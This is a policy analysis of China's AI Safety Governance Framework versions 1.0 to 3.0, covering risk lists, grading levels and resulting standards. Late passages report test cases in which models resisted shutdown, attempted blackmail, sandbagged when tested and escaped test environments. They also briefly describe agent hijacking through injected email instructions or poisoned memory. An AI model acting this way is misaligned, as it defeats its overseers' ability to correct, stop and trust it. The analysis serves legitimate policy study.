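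Among the real-world risks, the framework warns that AI failures in finance, energy or transport could threaten "socioeconomic security and stability". A payment system could stop working, for example, and leave shoppers unable to pay. The entry on cognitive warfare covers propagandists' threat to "social systems, and social order". The ethical group includes the risk that gradual, unplanned change will disrupt the "stable performance of traditional social order".

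These risks have little in common except their result, so a list sorted mostly by source has no single place for them. An official looking for advice on unrest would have to combine three rows of the table. Those rows contain six technical measures in total, none of which is about crowds or protests.

The lack of a heading for social stability is weak evidence that the drafters care little about it. The text also fits poorly with the claim that fear of unrest motivates the whole document, since the entry on crime covers terrorism and violence, the most obvious threats to public order, without mentioning stability. Wang Yingchun, the Shanghai AI researcher, treats stability as something the framework should protect, and Jiang quotes Wang naming it alongside national security and the long-term survival of humanity.

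### Work, resources and learning in version 2.0

Wang also thinks version 2.0 goes beyond familiar topics such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation" by bringing social structures and scientific activity into AI safety. Most of this material is in the new derivative class, and the clearest example is work.

The drafters moved from people's views on employment in version 1.0 to jobs themselves in version 2.0. They argue that as capital, technology and data become more important, labour loses value as a factor of production (an input an economy needs to make goods), "resulting in a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. If AI can replace workers' labour, they can charge less for it.

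The framework describes this as already happening, but the quoted passages contain no figures. They also omit a possible benefit. Sheehan and Singer note that the party hopes AI can help with an ageing population, and a country short of workers may welcome machines that reduce the need for labour. That would do little to help a translator or call-centre worker who loses a job now.

Version 2.0 keeps version 1.0's sentence about fertility and education almost word for word, according to Jiang's quotations. It therefore treats lost jobs and changing attitudes as separate problems. This is an improvement, because retraining or unemployment pay could help with lost jobs but would hardly affect attitudes.

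The framework warns that the "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure", in Jiang's paraphrase, is speeding up the consumption of electricity, land and water. Data centres need electricity to run their chips and often water to cool them. Their growth leaves less for others, such as farmers in a dry province, and the framework adds that it makes low-carbon development harder. In Chinese economic policy, "disorderly" often describes building without a proper plan, which suggests that the framework blames the rush to build more than AI itself. If so, the problem is one for planning officials, since developers can't fix it by changing their models.

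The entry on learning concerns people who rely on AI so heavily that they lose "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". A student who asks a chatbot for every essay may get good marks and never learn to build an argument. SESEC summarises the risk as a threat to education and innovation, so the country also suffers if fewer people can do original work. Geopolitechs reports that version 2.0 includes guidance for users on avoiding overuse. The advice is sensible, but students under deadline pressure are unlikely to follow it.

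### Research ethics and emotional dependence

Version 2.0 also covers scientific ethics in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, where AI makes specialist information more widely available. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced in China the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and he was later imprisoned there. AI had no part in that case, but it could help less qualified people attempt something similar. This entry differs from the one on weapons because the researchers may mean well. The likely victims are patients and research subjects, including children who never agreed to take part.

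Emotional dependence harms the user most directly. The drafters write that AI products that imitate human conversation can lead people to rely on them emotionally, which "in turn shapes their behavior" (quoted in Jiang). A companion chatbot is available at any hour and for as long as its user wants to talk, so a lonely person may come to prefer it to friends. The company that runs it then has unusual influence over that person, which it could use to sell a more expensive subscription.

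Version 1.0 did not list emotional dependence on AI as a risk, but its guidelines advised the public to protect minors from addiction to AI products and asked service providers to prevent harm to users' mental health. Version 2.0 added the risk a year later. In version 3.0, TC260 lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the application risks of embodied AI (robots and other machines with a body), which comes into close contact with people in companionship and nursing. Emotional dependence can therefore be a derivative risk when it involves a chatbot and an application risk when it involves a robot.

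### Three measures for cognitive warfare, one for uncontrollable AI

Version 1.0 lists three technical measures for cognitive warfare and one for uncontrollable AI. Given the rest of the table, these counts are weak evidence that the drafters cared more about propaganda than about losing control of AI.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Technical measures | The measure that fits the risk best |
|---|---|---|
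| Information and content safety | 1 | None; the only one protects the model from tampering |
| Information cocoons | 1 | Limits on profiling users |
| Cognitive warfare | 3 | Research on detecting AI-generated content |
| Discrimination and the intelligence divide | 1 | Filtering data and checking outputs, for discrimination only |
| Challenges to the traditional social order | 2 | None |
| Misuse of dual-use items, including weapons | 2 | Tracing the end use of AI systems |
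| AI becoming uncontrollable | 1 | Emergency controls, in key sectors only |

The number of technical measures listed for a risk is a poor guide to its importance. Ranking risks this way would put changing views on fertility level with nuclear weapons, and both above harmful content, which few people who follow Chinese AI policy would accept. Uncontrollable AI has only one technical measure, but so do 16 of the other 25 risks in the table.

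The count also depends on how many technical measures each group has, because each row draws only on its own group's measures. The cognitive group has three and the ethical group has two, so uncontrollable AI, which is in the ethical group, could have had at most two. If the drafters had put it among the risks from models, it might have picked up secure development standards even if they were no more worried about it.

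The number of measures also doesn't show how strong they are. Research on detecting AI content may produce a useful tool in five years or never, while an emergency control that worked could stop a dangerous system today.

The content of the measures is better evidence than their number. The measure for cognitive warfare names the risk, and the drafters had a particular tool in mind. For uncontrollable AI they had only a general precaution. They may have taken that risk less seriously, but it is equally possible that nobody could offer them a proven method in 2024. Similarly, the two measures for the traditional social order barely address it. Either way, a company that relied on the table would get less help with uncontrollable AI than with cognitive warfare.

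AI Safety in China said version 1.0 gave "substantial treatment" to the risks from the most advanced AI. That is fair for weapons and cyberattacks, which together have several detailed passages, but generous for uncontrollable AI, which has one sentence and one measure.

Other Chinese institutions rank AI risks openly. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but called it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Because the think tank gave its reason, readers can dispute the ranking, which they can't do with a row of codes.

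Sheehan and Singer look for priorities in China's binding rules, which officials have to enforce. They find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of those rules, while privacy, discrimination and the effects on labour have played a supporting role. By that measure, harmful content ranks well above the other risks, even though the table in version 1.0 lists only one technical measure for it, the same number as for uncontrollable AI.

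## Does the framework say which risks are the gravest?

Neither version ranks the risks on its list. In version 1.0, TC260 calls for sorting AI systems into tiers but doesn't describe the tiers. Version 2.0 improves on this with a five-level scale and three factors for choosing a level. But the scale compares AI systems with each other, so it doesn't show whether chemical weapons are a graver risk than biased lending.

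### Tiers without contents

In its measure on tiers, TC260 proposes grading AI systems by their features, functions and settings of use, then building a testing system around risk levels, according to MLex. The measure doesn't state how many tiers there should be or give an example of a system in the top one. SESEC describes version 1.0 as introducing only the "concept" of grading AI systems. An official could follow the measure and decide that a surgical robot needs closer checks than a photo filter without considering whether data poisoning is worse than cognitive warfare.

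Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for testing by risk level and for tiered management, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT adds that model developers struggle to put such abstract requirements into practice. The legal article *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* similarly found that graded governance of AI was taking shape as a concept in China but still lacked detailed rules. It recommended an AI law with duties that rise with the level of risk, as in the EU.

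The same measure in version 1.0 calls for registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold, as well as systems used in specific industries. TC260 doesn't state the threshold. Registered systems would need safeguards from design through maintenance.

Thresholds of this kind are usually based on the number of calculations used to train a model. More calculation tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the number before testing the model. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California's law on the most advanced models starts at 10^26. Without a figure, a Chinese developer can't tell whether the register would cover its model.

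The meaning of "reasoning" is also uncertain. It probably translates 推理 (*tuili*), which Chinese engineers also use for inference, meaning running a trained model to get answers. If TC260 meant reasoning, the register could include a small model that plans unusually well, but if it meant inference, the register would pick out systems with the capacity to serve many users, which reflects popularity more than danger.

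MLex notes that China already has a filing system for developers of large models that offer services to the public. The new register would therefore matter most for systems that are not offered to the public, such as a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. A loss of control could begin with such a model, so the missing figure matters for safety as well as for filing.

### Five levels, three factors

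SESEC lists the levels in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The upper four names closely resemble China's scale for industrial accidents, which sets grades by numbers such as the death toll. An accident that kills 30 or more people gets the top grade, and one that kills fewer than three usually gets the bottom grade. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report any such figures for the AI levels, and without them readers can tell which level is more serious but can't check whether a risk has been graded correctly.

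The risk level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The scenario matters because the same mistake does more damage in an operating theatre than in a video game. A more intelligent system can do more, and people may let it act with less supervision. Scale determines how many people a fault can affect.

All three factors describe the system and its surroundings, while risk managers more often ask how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Scenario and scale roughly indicate how bad it would be, but no factor directly covers whether anyone could undo the harm or would want to cause it, both of which matter a great deal for weapons.

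A risk level applies to a system in a particular use, so the entries in the risk list have no level of their own. Grading by use is sensible for hallucination, which could be a low risk in an app that writes birthday poems and a major one in intensive care. It works less well for uncontrollable AI, because a system that copies itself to other machines has left the setting in which someone graded it.

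The drafters seem to have regarded the scale as provisional. The CAC's release notice, in Geopolitechs's translation, describes version 2.0 as "exploring risk grading methods", and TC260 began work on a formal grading standard within days. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters leave each sector's regulators to adapt it.

CAICT's 2026 report describes a scheme for banks and insurers that gives an idea of what a sector's version could look like. It has four levels of autonomy, based on how people and AI divide the work. It separately ranks uses such as lending and customer service by their connection to customers' money and the institution's own money, and by their possible effect on markets. These criteria are easier to apply than "level of intelligence", since a bank can check whether its chatbot can move a customer's savings.

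### Grading a hospital tool and a downloadable model

Two hypothetical systems show how much the three factors leave to the grader's judgment. One is a triage tool that sorts emergency department patients by urgency, and the other is a general-purpose language model that anyone can download.

| Factor | Hospital triage tool | Downloadable general model |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Emergency care, where a wrong answer can kill | Anything from homework to hacking |
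| Level of intelligence | Narrow, since it only sorts patients | High, and users can add tools or further training |
| Scale | One hospital with 200 emergency patients a day | Ten million downloads and an unknown number of users |
| Plausible level | Considerable to extremely serious | Extremely serious for the model as a whole, but perhaps low for each separate use |

The triage tool's level depends on how the grader combines the factors. Suppose the grader scores each factor from 1 to 5, to match the five levels, and gives the tool 5 for scenario, 2 for intelligence and 1 for scale. The average is about 2.7, which rounds to the third level, "considerable". If the highest score decides, the tool is rated "extremely serious".

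The highest-score rule is safer for a patient with an undiagnosed heart attack, and it stops a hospital from excusing a dangerous tool because few people use it. But it would put almost everything in an emergency department at the top level, including software that only predicts waiting times, and regulators would have trouble finding the systems that most need their attention. The tool's level should arguably fall if a nurse checks every decision, but it isn't obvious which factor would reflect that.

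For the general model, the harder problem is deciding who grades the risk. The developer knows how capable the model is but not what people will do with it. A school that uses the model to suggest spelling exercises knows that its use is small and harmless, and could fairly call it low risk. Thousands of other users could say the same, but nobody would be responsible for grading the total risk, and fraudsters wouldn't grade their own use at all.

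The developer could instead grade the model once, before release, by its worst plausible use. This approach is more cautious and would probably put most capable open models in the top level. The government supports open-source AI, so regulators may be reluctant to read the scale that way.

### Is there a catastrophic category?

The top level, "extremely serious risk", would be a poor guide to which systems could cause a catastrophe. A biology model used by a dozen researchers has a tiny scale, so a grader who averages the factors might place it in the middle, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. A video recommendation app with 800 million users could rank higher without being able to cause a mass-casualty event.

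The classes of risk don't single out catastrophic risks either. Version 2.0 keeps weapons among the application risks, and uncontrollable AI among the derivative risks, alongside job losses and energy use. Its new governance principle comes closest, by referring to dangers to the survival and development of humanity. That fairly describes catastrophic risk, but the principle doesn't specify which of the listed risks it covers.

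European and Californian rule-makers have been more explicit about the gravest risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code agree to assess all four. METR (2025) posted a sample framework that follows the code and links systemic risk to foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a weapon,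 carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The European list identifies particular dangers for developers to test for, and the Californian definition sets a measurable threshold that a court can apply, but version 2.0's scale does neither.

The comparison is a little unfair to TC260 because its framework covers every kind of AI, while SB 53 and the code's section on systemic risk cover only the most powerful models. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, also grades most systems by how people use them. But the EU added separate duties for models that could cause large-scale harm in any setting, and TC260's five levels are no substitute for those duties.

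Some Chinese experts have proposed something closer to such an extra layer. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a November 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, calls for emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. According to the newsletter, official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, which suggests that experts are pushing this idea harder than political leaders are.

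Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes further and wants a law that lets the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend high-risk AI development. Zhou would set strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse. They would have to define extreme risk far more precisely than version 2.0 does.

### How experts read the priorities

Hong Yanqing considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. In the explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong writes that the framework has brought existential risks "into policy considerations". This is a modest claim, since officials can consider a risk and still rank it last. It is also well supported, because the new principle and the measures on human control clearly made these dangers more prominent. Sheehan and Singer consider such expert explainers useful but not a perfect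 guide to future regulation.

Wang Yingchun makes the stronger claim, reported by Jiang, that the framework holds a "bottom line" on humanity's long-term survival, national security and a stable society. In Chinese politics, a bottom line is a limit that officials must not let anyone cross, so on this reading human survival can't be traded for economic growth.

Wang names three bottom lines that can conflict, but doesn't rank them. If a laboratory nearly lost control of a model, publishing the details would help other developers avoid the same mistake but might alarm the public. An official who put survival first would publish, while one who put stability first might not. The five levels don't help to decide which should come first.

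Sheehan and Singer, who judge the party's priorities mostly by its binding rules, expect control of politically sensitive content to remain its top priority. They see the new attention to open-source models, weapons and loss of control as preparation for large-scale risks that may emerge later. They also think China currently gives AI's opportunities more weight than its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

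Binding rules are better evidence of priorities than commentaries on a CAC website, but they are slow to reflect new concerns. Chatbots produce forbidden content every day and censors have decades of practice in removing it, whereas nobody has yet had to deal with an AI that escaped human control. The lack of a binding rule on loss of control may therefore be due as much to regulators not knowing what to require as to their not caring about the risk.

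The think tank CAICT ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Its November 2025 report, which AI Safety in China summarises, sets priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | What CAICT places there |
|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely risks that current systems already show |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
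| Medium to low | Self-aware artificial general intelligence and loss of control |
| Low | For example, uses still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT rates the severity of losing control as very high, but gives the risk lower priority because it is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The think tank therefore agrees with Hong and Wang that the outcome would be terrible, and any disagreement is about how much to do now. Its ranking isn't an official reading of the framework either, since CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and TC260 works with the CAC.

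The ranking depends heavily on the estimate of likelihood, which is the weakest part of the method. CAICT concedes in the 2026 report that the probability of some events, such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons, is hard to calculate. The same report describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and in which, 84% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail people to avoid one. These results make it harder to treat loss of control as a problem for the distant future, but researchers designed the situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

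A method that lowers the priority of immature technologies will also tend to delay work on safeguards. If reliable safeguards take ten years to develop, that work is already urgent even if the danger is unlikely for the next five years.

CAICT puts more effort into risks it can measure now. For the November report it tested 15 open-source coding models and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report doesn't discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which AI Safety in China finds surprising because CAICT's president had earlier stressed their importance.

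### An academic alternative with a formula

Jia and colleagues, the mostly Guangzhou-based team behind the study of 523 cases, grade risks with explicit arithmetic. They adapt DREAD, a method that software engineers use to rate security threats. A grader scores each threat from 1 to 9 on damage, reproducibility (how reliably it happens again), exploitability (how easily someone can trigger it), affected users and discoverability (how easily someone can notice it). The researchers then combine the scores:

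- impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- probability = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

A panel of experts set these weights by comparing the factors in pairs. A grid then converts the two results into high, medium or low risk.

The researchers try the method on the chatbot that gave patients wrong information about prescription drugs. They score damage at 9 because some answers could kill, and affected users at 9 because the search engine is used worldwide, so the impact is 9. They score reproducibility at 7, exploitability at 8 and discoverability at 6, which gives a weighted probability of 2.8 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 7.2. On the grid, that impact counts as severe and that probability as frequent, so the risk is high.

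The formula also gives the invented triage tool a definite impact score, which is 6.2 with damage at 9 and affected users at 2. If 500 hospitals bought the tool and the score for affected users rose to 8, the impact would be 8.6. A hospital could see the weights and dispute them, which the three factors in version 2.0 don't allow.

The researchers note that poisoned training data is hard to discover, which lowers its probability score under their formula, even though a flaw that nobody notices can do harm for longer. They also demonstrate the grading on only one incident, so it isn't clear that two teams would reach the same result.

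Two of the researchers, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing, took a different approach with Li Zewei in *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, which proposes a framework for assessing generative AI. The three consider how faithful a system's output is, how deeply the system has spread into infrastructure and how far users accept its answers, and how well the government can manage it. When they tried the framework on clinical assistance, one risk that stood out was informal spread, which would presumably include a doctor consulting a chatbot that the hospital never approved. Official grading could easily miss that, because nobody would submit the chatbot for a grade.

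Jia and colleagues deliberately leave catastrophic risks out of their scale. They describe such risks as having very low probability, extreme impact, complicated causes and deep uncertainty, and want specialists to assess them case by case, outside ordinary regulation. The top score of 9 is for the worst harm that is still predictable and manageable. A search engine's bad advice about drugs already scores 9 for impact, so an engineered pandemic could not score higher.

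## How have the risk lists fed into standards and later versions?

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft AI Safety Standards System, its plan for the standards that would put the framework into practice. Any risk on the list could in principle lead to a standard. AI Safety in China (2025) reported that China's plans for technical standards had come to include frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most advanced models. But a plan doesn't require anyone to run tests, so the first standards released are better evidence of the list's effect.

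### Labels for AI-generated content

Fake content was among the first risks to get a standard. On 1 September 2025, the CAC's labelling rules took effect together with GB 45438-2025, a compulsory national standard on how to apply the labels. Recommended standards are marked "GB/T" instead of "GB".

The standard mainly addresses version 1.0's entry on AI output that confuses and misleads people. Providers must add explicit labels and implicit ones, which are hidden data identifying where the content came from. Online platforms must check uploaded files for this data and tell viewers what they find. If someone posts an AI-made picture of a flood without saying how it was made, followers should still see a notice.

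A screenshot of the picture wouldn't carry the hidden data, although the platform might still notice other signs of AI. The rules forbid people from removing labels, but users may ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months, which could help police find a forger.

### What chatbot providers have to test

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025 and deals mainly with harmful content. It is formally a recommendation, but ignoring it would be risky because companies that offer chatbots to the public generally have to assess the chatbots' safety and file with the CAC.

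TC260 lists 31 risks in the standard, in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, extremism and pornography;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets;
- harm to other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy;
- answers that are too inaccurate or unreliable for services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

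These overlap with version 1.0's entries on content safety, bias, data leakage and unreliable output. The framework and the standard influenced each other. The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, seven months before version 1.0, and that document already had the eight grounds of discrimination that the framework later included in its measure on filtering data.

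Under the 2024 document, a provider had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each kind of political or discriminatory content and 20 for each other risk. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from building a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything about Chinese politics or history.

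None of the 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A careful provider might include a question about nerve gas under extremism or violence, and would surely want the model to refuse it, but a provider could pass without including such a question.

Question banks are an even poorer test for loss of control, because they measure only what a model writes. A model would have to take a series of actions to copy itself or gain access to other machines, and testers can observe such attempts only if they give it tools and an environment to act in.

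Concordia AI monitors the dangers that the standard leaves out. In May 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. The standard may be part of the reason, since training a model to refuse bad requests reduces misuse and also helps a company pass the official tests, while work on loss of control does not help it pass.

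### Emergencies and risk grading

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, but AI Safety in China notes that they don't explicitly address frontier risks. TC260 issued them as a "practice guide", a voluntary document that is easier to publish than a national standard.

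A company would have to respond differently to an escaped model than to a data leak. It would have to find every machine running a copy, cancel any passwords and accounts the model had obtained, and warn the owners of other networks. A company that relied on the guidelines would have to work out most of this during the emergency.

Within days of releasing version 2.0, TC260 also called for organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. The standard would apply to AI systems in general, not to any one listed risk, and is meant to make the framework's five levels precise enough to use. A year later, version 3.0 still had an appendix of "grading principles" with the same three factors, which suggests that companies were still working mainly from principles.

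### From a listed risk to a binding rule

China adopted a binding rule on emotional dependence on AI much faster. TC260 first listed it as a risk in September 2025, and in December the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final regulation bans AI partners for minors but still encourages companion services in principle, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

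The framework may not have caused the regulation, since officials could already have been worried about companion chatbots. But the case shows that a risk's class doesn't determine how soon officials act on it. Emotional dependence and uncontrollable AI were both classed as derivative risks, yet uncontrollable AI had no comparable rule by late 2026.

Progress toward a general AI law has been slow. Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to include AI, but AI Safety in China notes that the amendment creates no new duties for developers and doesn't directly address specific risks, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks. Legal 500 reports that China's legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft.

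### What changed in version 3.0

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre among the bodies involved, but not CNCERT/CC, which organised the work on version 2.0. The regulator's own institutions therefore seem to have taken a larger part. The English text is about 80 pages, three times the length of version 1.0.

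The preface explains that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". This version keeps the three classes of inherent, application and derivative risks, but adds two groups at the start of the application class, one for AI agents and one for embodied AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that these additions reflect a structural change, because an agent's online actions can now have physical effects.

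The agent group has four entries, covering permissions, planning, tool use and memory. For example, a company might let an agent read its email, pay its invoices and remember its suppliers, but give it access to more accounts than the agent needs. A hidden instruction in an email could hijack the agent's goal, and a tampered tool could feed it false prices. If a thief plants a false bank account in its memory, the agent may keep paying the thief for months.

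TC260 had already studied agents in a 90-page report, which AI Safety in China describes as covering 11 threats across perception, planning, memory and action. The framework's entries on planning, tools and memory are divided similarly, so the report probably shaped them. Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing agent risks, which takes up 14 pages in English, compared with about three for the whole section on derivative risks.

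The group on embodied AI covers errors in perception, physical accidents, close contact with people, and machines that work together. The risk from machines working together differs most from the risks in version 1.0. One faulty robot in a warehouse might block an aisle, but if hundreds of robots coordinate, the fault could spread and stop the whole warehouse.

### Where version 3.0 puts loss of control

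Version 2.0 listed acquiring resources, self-replication and seizing control in one entry in the derivative class. In version 3.0, TC260 still counts AI that escapes human control as a derivative risk but has put some of the warning signs elsewhere. The table compares their places with those in version 1.0.

| Danger | Version 1.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Application class, ethical group | Derivative class |
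| AI acquires outside resources without permission | Application class, ethical group | Inherent class, model risks |
| AI deceives testers or hides its abilities | No entry | Inherent class, model risks |
| AI refuses to be shut down | No entry | Inherent class, model risks |
| AI agent starts a cyberattack on its own | No entry | Application class, cybersecurity group |

The most important addition is an entry in the class of inherent risks on model behaviour that "deviates from expectations". It covers the risk that a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get around safeguards. The model may also deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

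A box beside the entry describes cases reported in the industry. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task after a user told them to shut down. Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others, trying to improve their test scores, used flaws in the test environment to break out and enter real systems. According to the box, such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust.

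This entry is a clear improvement on the earlier versions. Developers can test for every behaviour it lists, and none depends on whether a model is self-aware. It again includes deception, which TC260 mentioned in its February 2024 document but left out of version 1.0. The entry is also now listed among the faults of models, where engineers are likely to look for it, and version 3.0 has a separate set of safeguards for inherent risks.

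Self-replication is not in the new entry or anywhere else in the inherent class. This is surprising, because self-replication is as testable as refusing a shutdown. A model that breaks out of a test environment and enters another network has also done part of what copying itself there would require.

Version 3.0 also changed the governance principles. In version 2.0, the fifth principle referred to risks that could threaten humanity's survival and development. Version 3.0 moves that concern to the first principle, next to national security and the public interest, and its fifth principle begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control. The rest of the fifth principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, closely following Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech as quoted by MIRI. Version 3.0 also proposes studying common rules for "catastrophic risks", but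 its principles don't define the term.

### Weapons and other changes to the list

Version 3.0 discusses cyber weapons in its cybersecurity group, alongside other attacks that use AI. This removes the overlap between version 1.0's two entries on hacking.

The inherent class doesn't mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even in its entry on improper training data, which covers false and biased material. It therefore doesn't list dangerous knowledge as a fault in the data, although version 2.0 had described how such knowledge could enter a model through training. Neither Xinhua's release notice for version 3.0 nor CCTV's report on the new version's priorities, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), mentions these weapons.

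Version 3.0 puts flaws in chips and software tools in the inherent class. Summaries of version 2.0 suggest that it had moved them to the application class. If so, version 3.0 moved them back.

The inherent class now has 17 entries, four more than in version 1.0. One new entry covers synthetic data, which is computer-generated data used to train other models. If developers train each model on the output of the last, small errors can build up, and rare cases may disappear from the data. Another new entry covers false statements about real people. The entry on data poisoning now also covers attackers who change an agent's memory or the documents a system searches, without touching the training data.

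A new entry on unreliable safety mechanisms criticises both open and closed models. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't update every copy. With a closed model, the developer alone decides the safety rules, which outsiders find hard to check. Both criticisms are fair, but they also suit a government that supports open-source models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed.

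Version 3.0 is still guidance, though Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told CCTV that China still lacks regular specialist tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The framework has listed the first two risks since 2024, but that has not been enough to produce routine tests for them.

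Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer assessment system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV that industry groups could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, some of which might become industry or national standards.

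### The warnings of September 2026

Four days before the release of version 3.0, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC, the country's AI regulator, had flagged the risk of loss of control together with the risk of AI combined with biology. The framework had always listed the two separately, but both could cause mass deaths, and neither is among the 31 risks in the standard for chatbots.

The day after the release, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help someone make biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to version 3.0 and said that China took AI's "inherent and derivative" risks very seriously. Guo didn't estimate how likely or serious the biological danger was. Guo also didn't name application risks, the class that included weapons in versions 1.0 and 2.0, but this was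 probably loose wording, and Guo did mention preventing misuse. The answer shows that diplomats now use the framework's vocabulary and cite the framework as China's response to extreme risks.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

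By November, officials were preparing wider safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of reports by Bloomberg and others. The reports linked the plan to fears that AI could escape human control, and mentioned monitoring job losses and protecting affected workers. They gave no timetable.
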